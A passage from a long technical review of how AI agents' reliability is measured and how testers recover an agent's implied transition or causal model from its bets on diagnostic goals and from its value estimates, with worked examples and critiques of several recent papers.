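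Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, averaged over tasks. A task with five identical outcomes scores 1, while one with four successes and one failure scores 0.36. Agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that always fails would score 1, so the least accurate agent in the table, at 16.7 per cent, still scores 0.80. Estimating p from five runs also overstates consistency, so an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

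Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score that also counts variation in the agent's actions and costs. The model scored 62.8 per cent for accuracy and 0.61 for consistency on one of the two benchmarks, and 79.5 per cent and 0.84 on the other. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved much more than reliability over two years, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and they ran each with only one scaffold.

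One measure of sensitivity to rewording is an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals. With each instruction reworded in five ways, this ratio ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across models. The ratio can hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio would still be 1.

The theorems do not distinguish between two wordings of the same goal. If an agent chooses well under one wording and badly under another, the tester has to decide which wording the premise covers or require the agent to do well under every wording. Choosing the best wording after seeing the results would make the agent look more competent than it is.

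The models coped much better when the researchers changed date formats or renamed the fields returned by a tool. But these changes affect only how the environment presents information, not what the agent's actions do, so we can learn little from them about how agents cope with changed rules.

### Worlds with hidden rules and a known best score

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a better test of changed rules. The researchers draw the parameters of a mathematical problem at random and calculate the best possible score before any agent begins. A language model then turns the problem into an interactive world with a story and at least ten tools. Drawing new parameters changes the rules of the world.

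In one world, the agent manages a warehouse with three products for six days. The forecasts can be misleading, but the agent can investigate a product to find its true demand. A truck carries at most six units a day, unsold stock takes up space, and lost sales are permanent. A simple default policy that trusts the forecasts earns 22.74, while the best plan earns 45.01. The score is

(agent's result − default result) ÷ (best result − default result)

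with anything below 0 counted as 0. This isn't one minus the failure rate. An agent that earned 33.88 in the warehouse would score 0.5, although it had achieved 75 per cent of the best result.

Shen and colleagues compared three forms of the same problems. In the written-out form, the model receives the whole problem and gives an answer. In the interactive forms it must act step by step, either knowing the parameters from the start or having to discover them. The model can run Python code in every form. The table shows average scores on inventory, routing and three other kinds of planning problem:

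| Model | Written out | Interactive, parameters given | Interactive, parameters hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.962 | 0.231 | 0.204 |
| The same model after training on such worlds | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.999 | Not reported | 0.429 |

Before training, the smaller model could solve almost all of the problems in written form but did little better than the default policy when it had to act. About 96 per cent of this drop in performance remained when the model received the parameters at the start, so missing information explains very little of it. In one run, the model discovered the value of every item it could buy, then spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods. After training, it planned all seven periods together and scored 1.

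This comparison resembles the experiment of Zhu and colleagues, who gave a planner the true model to find out whether missing knowledge caused its failures. Here the agents seem to fail mostly at turning knowledge into a sequence of actions, so written questions about a world's rules can't replace a test of behaviour in that world.

The gap between the untrained and trained models was wider in larger worlds. In one kind of problem, the untrained model's score fell from 0.432 with 6 items and 5 periods to 0.085 with 11 items and 11 periods, while copies trained separately for each size scored 0.843 and 0.946. This is encouraging evidence that models can learn to carry out long plans, but it comes from a single training run and one evaluation seed. The best possible score also assumes complete information from the start, so an agent that must spend resources to discover the parameters may not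 reach it.

These worlds don't meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, because the rules are partly hidden and some losses are permanent. Each world also has one fixed goal, such as maximising profit, as in most benchmarks of generated levels.

### What language-model agents have been shown to meet

No published test shows that a language-model agent meets any of the theorems' competence premises. The nearest result is on Shen and colleagues' written-out problems, where Qwen3.7-Max averaged 0.999, close to the best possible. However, the model answered from complete descriptions and did not have to act in an environment.

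Some results are clear evidence against competence. If every task in *OSWorld 2.0* is solvable, the models shown had an average failure rate of at least 0.9 on its tasks of 137 to 163 minutes. A newer model might do much better, but even excellent scores on this benchmark wouldn't establish a premise about bets on known transition probabilities. Nobody has yet reported giving language-model agents those bets across a whole environment.

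### A feasible test in a text world

The test could use a world with three places, run by a program that accepts only two actions, "left" and "right". From each place, each action leads to each of the three places with a fixed probability. The tester knows all 18 of these transition probabilities (3 × 2 × 3), and every message gives the agent's location.

Every prompt could contain the same record of past moves for the agent to estimate the probabilities from. If the prompt stated the probabilities, the agent's bets would show little more than its ability to use the instructions. The record has to be long, because with only 100 examples of a move that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, even an agent that used them perfectly would typically misestimate the probability by about 0.046. Over 25 attempts, that error shifts the expected number of successes by more than one, which can be enough to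 break a failure limit of 0.1. With 1,000 examples of each action from each place, or 6,000 in all, the typical shift is about a third of a success.

The tester then offers diagnostic goals with 5, 10 and 25 attempts, which correspond to depths of 11, 21 and 51. For each transition, the agent faces every threshold k from 0 to one less than the number of attempts. That makes 40 bets per transition, or 720 altogether. The tester words each bet in two ways and presents each wording twice, swapping the roles of "left" and "right" to detect an agent that just prefers one word. This brings the total to 2,880 prompts.

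Each query starts a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The number of queries depends on what the tester wants to establish:

| Purpose | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Read the choice probabilities directly from an open model that answers without reasoning first | 2,880 prompts × 1 | 2,880 |
| Look for clear failures in any model | 2,880 prompts × 20 runs | 57,600 |
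| Repeat with one probability changed in the record | 2,880 prompts × 20 runs | 57,600 |
| Repeat with the true probabilities stated | 2,880 prompts × 20 runs | 57,600 |
| Check that the agent carries out its bets | 1,080 full runs × about 40 moves | 43,200 |
| Establish a limit of 0.1 on wrong choices for every prompt, with 95% confidence overall | 2,880 prompts × 105 runs without an error | 302,400 |

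A first study would therefore need about 216,000 queries if the tester can't read the model's probabilities. The full confirmation is worthwhile only if the agent passes this first study, and it needs more runs if the agent makes occasional mistakes.

Changing one action's probability tests whether the agent's bets on that action follow the new record while its other bets stay the same. Stating the true probabilities helps separate poor learning from poor betting. If the agent can run code, it should have the same access to code execution in every condition. The result then applies to the agent and its tools together.

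The full runs cover 20 attempts at one goal for each transition and depth. Each run takes about 40 moves on average, assuming three moves per attempt to allow for the return journey. Whether a well-placed bet wins depends on luck, so the tester should count how often the agent completes all the required attempts.

An agent that always bets on "at most k" would do much worse here than in the 20-state world. With 25 attempts and every probability equal to one third, its average failure rate would be about 0.28, so an average of 0.05 would be much stronger evidence of competence here.

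If an agent passes with a failure rate of at most 0.1 on every diagnostic goal, Cifuentes's formula limits the error in its implied model. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.59 with 5 attempts, 0.36 with 10 and 0.19 with 25, so only the bets with the most attempts provide much information about the agent's knowledge. Adding bets with 100 attempts would reduce the limit to about 0.08 but require 7,200 more prompts. Testing a single transition, as Lu and colleagues propose, would take only 25 bets at 25 attempts, not counting repeats and rewording, but their error limit doesn't strictly apply to a language model whose answers vary.

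## Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices

A tester can turn an agent's answers to the diagnostic bets into a transition table. The method uses only the agent's first action on each bet, so the tester doesn't have to look inside the agent or wait to see whether the bet wins. Richens and colleagues devised it as part of their proof, and Nayebi adapted it to agents that randomise.

### Finding where the agent switches

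Suppose a tester wants to know what the courier's choices imply about crossing from the near bank. With 10 attempts, the procedure is:

1. Set a threshold k, starting at 0.
2. Offer the courier the two incompatible options of the diagnostic goal: "cross" commits it to at most k successes in its next 10 attempts, and "wait" to more than k.
3. Record the first action, reset the courier and raise k by one.
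4. Stop after k = 10 and find the threshold at which the courier changed its bet.

The true crossing probability is 0.7, which gives these chances of winning:

| k | "At most k" wins | "More than k" wins | Failure rate of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | 0.38 |
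| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.97 |

An optimal courier bets on "more than k" for the seven thresholds from 0 to 6 and switches at k = 7. Nayebi's estimator counts those bets:

P̂ = (number of "more than" bets − ½) ÷ N

Here N is the number of attempts, and the tester raises estimates below 0 to 0 and lowers those above 1 to 1. The courier's choices give an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the courier switches at k = 70, which gives 0.695. If the agent randomises, the tester adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than k" instead of counting bets.

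With 10 attempts, a perfect courier would switch at k = 7 for any crossing probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so its choices can't distinguish these values. With 100 attempts, the range shrinks to 0.694–0.704. Subtracting the half makes little difference with many attempts. Richens and colleagues subtract it in their algorithm but leave it out when they prove their general error bound.

### What wrong choices do to the estimate

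If the courier answers every bet correctly except at k = 3, where it bets on "at most 3", Nayebi's estimate falls by one step, from 0.65 to 0.55. A second mistake of the same kind would lower it to 0.45, whereas one in the other direction, such as betting on "more than 9", would bring it back to 0.65.

The original algorithm of Richens and colleagues raises k only until the agent first bets on "at most k", so it would stop at k = 3 and return 0.25. Their theorem allows an error this large because the courier's failure rate on that bet is 0.99, and at that rate the error limit with 10 attempts is above 1. The courier's average failure rate over the 11 bets is only 0.09, so Nayebi's version is the better choice for a tester who can establish only a low average.

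Occasional lapses don't cancel out. If the courier makes the wrong bet 10 per cent of the time at every threshold, the estimate from 100 attempts is 0.656. In general, a lapse rate of e shifts the estimate by about e(1 − 2P), towards one half, where P is the true probability. The shift matters most for transitions that never happen, which would be estimated at about 0.10 with a 10 per cent lapse rate. A world with 20 states has many such transitions, so the estimated probabilities of the 20 possible next states would add up to about 2.7 instead of 1.

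The estimator treats each transition separately, so these probabilities need not add up to 1, which makes their sum a useful check. The bet at k = N is another check, because "at most N" can't lose there and any other answer is a lapse.

The agent must also understand the goal as the tester meant it. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that many pairings of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour, so recovering both from behaviour requires further assumptions. In this method, the tester supplies the goal, but a courier that read "at most k" as "fewer than k" would switch one threshold late, and the estimate would be 0.75 with 10 attempts or 0.705 with 100.

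### The number of bets

A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. With 50 attempts, each transition needs 51 thresholds, so the full set contains 102,000 bets.

Richens and colleagues suggest a binary search, which starts with the middle threshold and halves the range after each bet. This takes about six bets per transition, or 12,000 in all, but is much more sensitive to mistakes. If the courier wrongly bets on "at most 25" at the start, the search never tests higher thresholds, and the estimate can't exceed 0.49.

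The length of each goal is another difficulty. A bet on 50 attempts has about 10¹⁵ sequences when written out in full, so in their experiment Richens and colleagues used bets with only two sequences, one of all successes and one of all failures. The tester first asks whether one success or one failure is more likely. The courier chooses success, so the tester offers a choice between 10 successes in a row and m failures in a row, starting at m = 1 and increasing m.

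The chance of 10 successes is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. The chance of m failures is 0.3 for m = 1, 0.09 for m = 2 and 0.027 for m = 3, so it first falls below 0.028 at m = 3, where the courier switches. The tester again subtracts a half from the switching point, solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5 and gets P = 0.724. With 100 successes, the courier switches at m = 30 and the estimate is 0.701.

The chance of 100 successes in a row is about 3 in 10¹⁶, so a tester has to calculate failure rates from the true transition table. Small errors in the agent's beliefs also cause very high failure rates on these bets. A courier that believes the probability of success is 0.65 will bet on 41 failures in a row over 100 successes in a row, although the failures are nearly a million times less likely, so its failure rate on that bet is almost exactly 1. On the "at most k" bets with 100 attempts, the same courier's worst failure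 rate would be only about 0.8.

### Recovery in a random 20-state world

In the random world that Richens and colleagues used, with its 20 states and 5 actions, each action could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then questioned them at goal depths from 10 to 600. This table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

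| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Although every agent failed completely on some goals, the errors were low, at least for the agents with more experience.

Richens and colleagues also report that the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of depth, like the error bound in their theorem. Depth here means the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stays within 0.04, so the trend compares better agents with worse ones and doesn't mean that deeper questions keep improving the estimate for a given agent. In the table, errors hardly change beyond a depth of 200.

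The method seems to have recovered almost exactly what the agents believed, so the remaining errors are probably the agents' own. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps provide about 100 examples of each if they are evenly spread. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 examples gives an average error of 0.032. With 2,000 steps, the average error is 0.071. Both are very close to the errors at which the recovery levelled off.

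The appendix explains that recovery worked so well because each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and answered each bet by calculating which option was more likely under that model. The recovery algorithm used only these choices, but they all followed from a single set of probabilities. The agents were therefore optimal by their own beliefs, and in that case the method recovers those beliefs even if they are false.

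The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can recover a transition model from a consistent planner's choices. But it doesn't show whether training for competence produces a model, because the researchers supplied one. It also doesn't show what the algorithm would return for an agent whose choices don't follow from any single transition table.

### Recovering a causal model

Richens and Everitt had used switching points a year earlier to recover causal models. They vary the environment instead of the goal.

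For example, suppose that whether the courier's river is passable tonight depends on the water level. The clerk scores 1 for sending the courier if the river is passable and 0 if it isn't, or can post the letter for a certain score of 0.45. A tester sets the water low with probability α and high otherwise, and tells the clerk the value of α. At high water the river is never passable. If the clerk switches from posting the letter to sending the courier at α = 0.5, then

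0.5 × (chance that the river is passable at low water) = 0.45

and the clerk's choices imply a chance of 0.9. Repeating this with other mixtures of changes reveals the remaining probabilities and which variables directly influence which. The tester has to know the clerk's scores, since otherwise the equation has too many unknowns.

The switch is less informative if the clerk is imperfect. A clerk who may lose up to 0.05 by choosing the worse option could switch anywhere between α = 0.44 and α = 0.56, so the implied chance could be anything from 0.81 to 1.

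Richens and Everitt tested their algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. As they allowed the agent more regret, they measured how often the recovered diagram was wrong and how inaccurate its probabilities were, and compared both with random guessing. They scaled regret by the difference in average score between the two decisions, so a value of 1 means always choosing the worse one.

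Two variables are the smallest case in which the direction of causation matters. Only three diagrams are possible: the first variable influences the second, the second influences the first, or neither influences the other. The number of possible diagrams grows very quickly with more variables, so success with two doesn't show that the method would be practical for a realistic environment.

### Certifying one transition at a time

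Lu and colleagues want to find out which transitions an agent can be trusted on, rather than recover the whole table. They let the agent bet on either exactly r successes or exactly r + 1. With 10 attempts, a perfect courier prefers r + 1 until r = 7, when it switches because seven successes are more likely than eight. The estimated success probability is then (7 + ½)/11, or about 0.68.

Each choice also bounds the crossing probability. An optimal agent would bet on seven successes over six only if that probability were at least 7/11 (0.64), and on seven over eight only if it were at most 8/11 (0.73). The true value of 0.7 lies between these bounds, so the transition receives a certificate.

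If the courier believes the probability is 0.8, it will bet on eight successes over seven. An optimal agent would do this only if the true probability were above 0.73, so the transition fails the test. Allowing a failure rate of δ = 0.1 lowers this limit to 0.706, which is still too high. At δ = 0.2 the limit is 0.68, and the transition passes despite the courier's mistake. The tester's choice of δ therefore determines how wrong an agent can be and still receive a certificate.

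Lu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in another world with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error of certified transitions was 0.67 percentage points. The general formula of Richens and colleagues gives a limit of about 5.6 points, calculated by adding the actual error to the reported 5.31-point gap between that limit and the error. The corresponding gap for the new method is 0.35 points. Lu and colleagues compare the older formula's gap with the new method's limit, which are different measures.

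That comparison is still unfair because n is the number of attempts in one formula and the depth of the goal in the other. A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, at which the older limit is about 4 points. Richens and colleagues' sharper formula for near-optimal agents gives about 3 points. The new limit is therefore four to six times tighter, rather than the "nearly 15-times" that Lu and colleagues report.

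The tight limit also covers few transitions:

| Allowed failure rate δ | Certified with 25 attempts | Certified with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% |

### Does certification assume the answer?

The tester must already know a transition's true probability to decide whether the transition passes, so the tester learns nothing new about the world from the agent's estimate.

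Lu and colleagues reply that they want to find where an agent's implied model is accurate, not to learn about the world, so they need true values to compare it with. These could come from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. They add that only the pass-or-fail decision uses the true values, while the estimate comes entirely from the agent's choices.

This is a reasonable defence of certification as an audit, just as an examiner needs to know the answers. But it weakens one of their results, that errors are much lower on certified transitions than on the rest and fall as the number of attempts rises. This is largely guaranteed, because a transition is certified only if the agent's choices fit its true probability.

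The audit also requires many observations outside a simulator. For a crossing probability of 0.7, with 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the range that qualifies for a certificate is only about 0.014 wide. To measure the true probability to within 0.007 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to observe about 16,000 crossings. A looser standard would require fewer observations, but it would also pass agents with less accurate models.

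Lu and colleagues tried to show that certificates predict success on longer tasks. They used a maze with 625 squares, an agent that had taken 30,000 random steps, and a standard of δ = 0.1 with 100 attempts. In one task, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. In the other, they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, and the agent often bumped into walls or went in circles.

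We would expect this result if the certificates are useful, but it comes from one pair of tasks, and the researchers positioned the objects after seeing which transitions had passed. The failures may also have a simpler explanation. The maze has 3,125 combinations of square and move, so the agent had tried each about ten times on average, and some much less often. Counting how often it had tried each combination might have predicted the same failures without any bets.

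Lu and colleagues' further test, in what they call an Atari-based environment with 100 states and 5 actions, is harder to interpret. At δ = 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100, although their theorem predicts a fall. With 100 attempts, their formula allows an error of at most about 0.008 on a certified transition, so the reported figures can't be errors on transitions that met the theorem's conditions. They also don't say what kind of agent they used, so the result is not evidence that the method works on a neural network that plays Atari games.

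### What this shows about trained networks

The agents that Lu and colleagues describe also had a built-in model. In the 20-state world, the researchers used each agent's random steps to estimate a table of transition probabilities, treated all outcomes as equally likely where the agent had no data, and had the agent plan with the table. The maze agent found its routes by running a standard shortest-path algorithm on such a table. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, recovering the model could show how accurate it was, but could not have shown that an agent lacked one.

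These papers offer proposals for neural networks. Richens and colleagues point out that several reinforcement-learning agents already accept goals written in the same formal language as the diagnostic bets, and can attempt new ones without further training. They suggest recovering these agents' transition models to help debug their behaviour. Nayebi suggests that bets against lotteries with known odds could suit the most advanced AI agents in open-ended settings, because a tester can use them after any history without assuming how the environment changes.

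The lottery bets reveal one probability after one history. To predict what happens after new histories, the tester also needs rules for updating probabilities as the agent acts and observes. Nayebi proves that the tester can recover these rules from the bets if a few core predictions determine all the others through linear equations, and expects this to hold only in restricted settings that the tester can reset.

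Even there, recovering the model takes many tests. With 5 core predictions, 5 actions and 20 possible observations, the tester needs 505 different tests after each of 5 histories. If the predictions after those histories are moderately distinct, Nayebi's guarantee requires about 100 lotteries per test for a perfect agent, or roughly 250,000 in total.

A more informative experiment would use a network that learned to pursue goals without any explicit model. Researchers could train it on ordinary navigation and on bets about some transitions, then ask it to bet on transitions left out of those bets. If it switched its answer near the right thresholds, it must have learned those probabilities from its other experience. If it switched back and forth as k rose, its answers wouldn't correspond to any single probability, although Nayebi's formula would still return a number. Researchers should therefore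 report both the estimate and how often the agent switched.

### Recovery from a limited number of noisy answers

The proofs assume that a tester can learn exactly what the agent would do, including the probability of each choice if the agent randomises. In practice, a tester often sees only one choice at a time. Levine presents this as an open problem for the causal method: if each query returns a single sampled action, how many experiments does it take to recover the diagram and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how does that number depend on the agent's regret?

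For a single transition, the sampling error of Nayebi's estimator is easy to calculate. With 50 attempts, there are 51 bets, and random errors in the answers partly cancel. If the answers are independent, one answer per bet gives a standard error of at most 0.07, and ten answers per bet reduce that limit to 0.023. However, more answers don't correct for the agent's own lapses. If the courier makes the wrong bet 10 per cent of the time, repeated sampling gives an estimate of about 0.65, whereas a perfect courier's choices would give 0.69.

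The causal method is harder to analyse because the tester has to search for the mixture at which the agent switches. Near that point the two options are almost equally good, so an imperfect agent's choices are least reliable where the tester needs them most. The method then works out the diagram from many such switching points, each with its own error. A small error could remove a weak influence from the diagram or add one that doesn't exist.

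Levine suggests starting with diagrams of two variables, where a researcher can calculate every model consistent with the agent's behaviour and compare this set with what the algorithm returns from sampled choices. In the clerk's case, a permitted loss of 0.05 already leaves every value from 0.81 to 1 possible. No number of queries to that clerk can guarantee a narrower range, so a useful answer to the problem would give the number needed to get close to this range.

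## Recovering dynamics from an agent's value estimates

An agent's choices show only which option it prefers, so a tester needs many bets to work out a single probability. Many reinforcement-learning agents also estimate how good each option is. These estimates contain more information, and a tester can sometimes recover a transition model from them using goals as simple as "reach this square".

### What a value estimate contains

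A value function V(s) gives the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) gives the total it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for each step of delay.

The Bellman equation connects these values to the transition model:

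Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and r(s′) is the reward for arriving there. The part in square brackets is the landing value of s′, which is that reward plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Q is the average of these landing values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Training normally uses this equation to improve the value estimates. If a tester has the values and knows the rewards, only the probabilities are unknown.

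### Why one goal's values fit many environments

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing for anything else. With discount factor γ, a move to a square d steps from the exit has a value of γ^d. At one junction, "left" leads to square A and "right" to square B, both three steps from the exit, so with γ = 0.9 both moves have a value of 0.729. Swapping the two passages, so that "left" led to B and "right" to A, would leave every value in the maze unchanged. The values therefore show how far from the exit each move leaves the agent, but not which square it reaches.

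*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions of the state. Adding policies and functions rules out more models, until only the true one remains. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, it is enough to use 20 independent functions and 5 policies that together try every action.

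Those functions can be arbitrary, however, and an agent with one goal learns only value functions for that goal. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proved that even if we know the value of every possible policy for one reward, several models are usually consistent with those values. Planning with any of these models produces an optimal policy. For example, the courier's model can be completely wrong about the weather if the weather never affects its deliveries.

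DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and the agent's own choices but not the next state. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero agents trained on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted a policy's value less accurately the more that policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data. So a strong agent's model can be unreliable about behaviour the agent seldom tries.

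### How several goals remove the ambiguity

To see how a second goal helps, suppose the courier's river has an island. A crossing from the near bank reaches the far bank with probability 0.7, returns the courier to the near bank with probability 0.2 and leaves it on the island with probability 0.1. From the island, each attempt to reach the far bank succeeds with probability 0.25; otherwise the courier stays on the island. The courier scores 1 for reaching the far bank, which ends the run, and γ is 0.5.

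The value of being on the near bank is then 0.8, and the value of being on the island is 0.4. The landing values are 1 for the far bank, 0.4 for the near bank and 0.2 for the island. An outsider who knows these values but not the probabilities can write:

P(far) + 0.4 P(near) + 0.2 P(island) = 0.8

The true probabilities satisfy this equation, but so do 0.75, 0 and 0.25, along with infinitely many other combinations.

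Now give the courier a second goal, to reach the island. If crossings from either bank end on the island one time in ten, landing on either bank is worth about 0.091 and the value of crossing is about 0.182:

0.091 P(far) + 0.091 P(near) + P(island) = 0.182

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equation gives P(island) = 0.1. The first equation then gives 0.7 for the far bank and 0.2 for the near bank.

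The same method works in larger worlds. The landing values form a matrix M with one row per goal and one column per state, and the probabilities for each action solve the linear system MP = Q. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved how many goals are enough if the values are exact:

| Type of finite world | Sufficient number of goals |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
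| At most N possible next states for each action, and the tester knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N possible next states for each action, but the tester doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any stochastic world | As many as there are states |

These numbers hold for almost all reward functions, but some common reward functions are exceptions. In a deterministic world, the tester looks for the state whose landing value equals Q, which works only if no two states have the same landing value. The maze doesn't meet this condition because it rewards only the exit. Adding a small random amount to the reward for each square breaks the ties.

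*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already shown that a single value function is enough to recover the transitions of a deterministic environment if every state has a different value. If some states share a value, Adamczyk suggests listing the possible next states that fit each of several value functions and keeping those that appear on every list.

The estimates must also be accurate enough to tell states apart. With one goal and γ close to 1, the error in both papers must be less than about a quarter of the smallest gap between landing values. In a corridor 21 steps long with γ = 0.99, the two landing values furthest from the exit are 0.818 and 0.810, so the estimates must be accurate to about 0.002.

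Testing more policies or discount factors can't always replace testing extra goals. Suppose a current carries the courier to one of three shores it can never leave, which give 0, 1 and 2 points per step. The average is 1 point if each shore is equally likely, but also if the courier reaches only the first and third shores, each half the time. Letcher and colleagues prove that in such worlds a tester can't distinguish the two cases from the values for a single reward, whatever policies and discount factors they try.

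### P-learning step by step

In a small world, a tester can solve the linear system directly. For larger ones, Letcher and colleagues introduced P-learning. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts value estimates to fit the environment, whereas P-learning adjusts a model of the environment to fit the value estimates. The tester holds the agent's Q-values, its policy, the reward functions and the discount factor fixed, and fits only a candidate transition model:

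1. Pick a state, an action and a goal.
2. Use the candidate model to predict the next state.
3. Calculate the landing value of that state from the agent's own estimates, and compare it with the agent's Q-value for the original action.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the difference, and repeat with other states, actions and goals.

If the environment is stochastic, the tester draws two predictions in step 2 so that chance variation doesn't bias the adjustment. The procedure needs no new experience of the environment.

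In a finite world, P-learning has a unique answer if M has full rank, meaning that the goals provide as many independent equations as there are states. Otherwise, it converges to whichever of the best-fitting models is closest to its starting guess. A tester can check for this dependence by running P-learning from several starting guesses and comparing the results.

Letcher and colleagues show that if there are as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values fits exactly one table of transition probabilities, although some entries may be negative. Even an untrained network's random estimates would produce a table, so recovering one is not evidence that an agent knows its world until the tester compares it with the true probabilities.

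The premise here is that the value estimates are accurate, which doesn't require competence. A courier that chooses at random but predicts its own results perfectly would satisfy it. The premise is also close to the conclusion, because when γ is 0 and each goal is to land in a particular state, the Q-values are the transition probabilities. As described earlier, Richens and colleagues proved that perfect choices on such next-step goals reveal none of these probabilities, so the additional information comes from the value estimates and not from better performance.

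### FourRooms, with 1, 4 and 20 goals

Letcher and colleagues first tested their method on FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares and four moves. They trained value-based neural networks, with ten training runs per setting, and extracted a model from each network's estimates. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted models and tested them on two unseen goals that involved reaching a target while avoiding unsafe squares.

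| Version | What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Policies trained inside the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes where it intended unless a wall blocks it | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | It goes the intended way half the time and sideways otherwise | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

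The first two results match the theory. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random amounts to the reward to prevent ties, and the extracted model had no errors. In the windy version, they restricted the fitting procedure to five possible next states (the current square and its four neighbours), so four goals should be enough.

The teleporting version did better than the theory guarantees, since the general result requires 68 goals. Every move outside the four teleporting squares is deterministic, which probably made the model easier to recover.

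### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions, and never rewarded them for reaching a particular speed. The agents' value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained inside that model were nearly optimal on three unseen goals: a more distant fingertip position, specific joint angles and specific joint velocities.

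P-learning compares estimates for successive states, so errors that affect both similarly may partly cancel. That could explain how poor estimates produced a good model. The theory doesn't guarantee this result, because in a continuous world with rewards of this kind, a guarantee would require infinitely many goals covering the whole range of states.

In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The model extracted from an agent trained on four positions had an error of 0.0067. Policies trained inside this model did well on three new tasks, including reaching a given speed and climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. The models extracted from this agent and from a second agent, trained on four velocities instead of positions, were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

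The low error in MountainCar is less impressive than it looks, because the car moves at most 0.07 units per step on a track 1.8 units long. If the researchers normalised the error by the variance of the next state, as is usual, a model that predicted no movement would have an error of about 0.006 across the full range of states. In both MountainCar and Reacher, the fitted network also starts out predicting almost no change. This shared starting point may be one reason the two MountainCar models had such similar errors.

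The policies are better evidence, because it is impossible to plan a way to gain speed in a model where nothing moves. They show that the value estimates contained usable information about velocity, but not that the original agents used it, since the researchers extracted the model and did the planning themselves.

### A correlation across network sizes

Letcher and colleagues also tested whether better Reacher agents contain better models. They trained networks of 42 sizes, with one to six layers and 32 to 2,048 units per layer, using ten runs per size and keeping the task, the four goals and the other training settings the same. The rank correlation between an agent's return (its total discounted reward) and the error of its extracted model was −0.98. They also trained policies inside the extracted models, and the return of these policies on unseen goals had a correlation of 0.95 with the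 original agent's return.

This is good evidence that the two improve together in Reacher, but it doesn't test the theorem. The researchers varied network size, and a larger network may improve both the agent's behaviour and its value estimates without either causing the other. Return also measures how well an agent acts, whereas the theorem's premise concerns how accurately it predicts. And the theorem doesn't apply to any of the networks, because four goals are too few.

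A closer test would use a small world with known probabilities. Researchers could keep the network the same, vary the number of goals and the accuracy of the value estimates, and check whether the model's error stays within the theorem's limit. The FourRooms experiment did part of this by varying the number of goals.

### Edited states in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) studied Crafter, a more complicated procedurally generated world. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with a new map in every episode. The player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The neural agent in the study was trained for 10 billion steps, sees only part of the map and has no memory.

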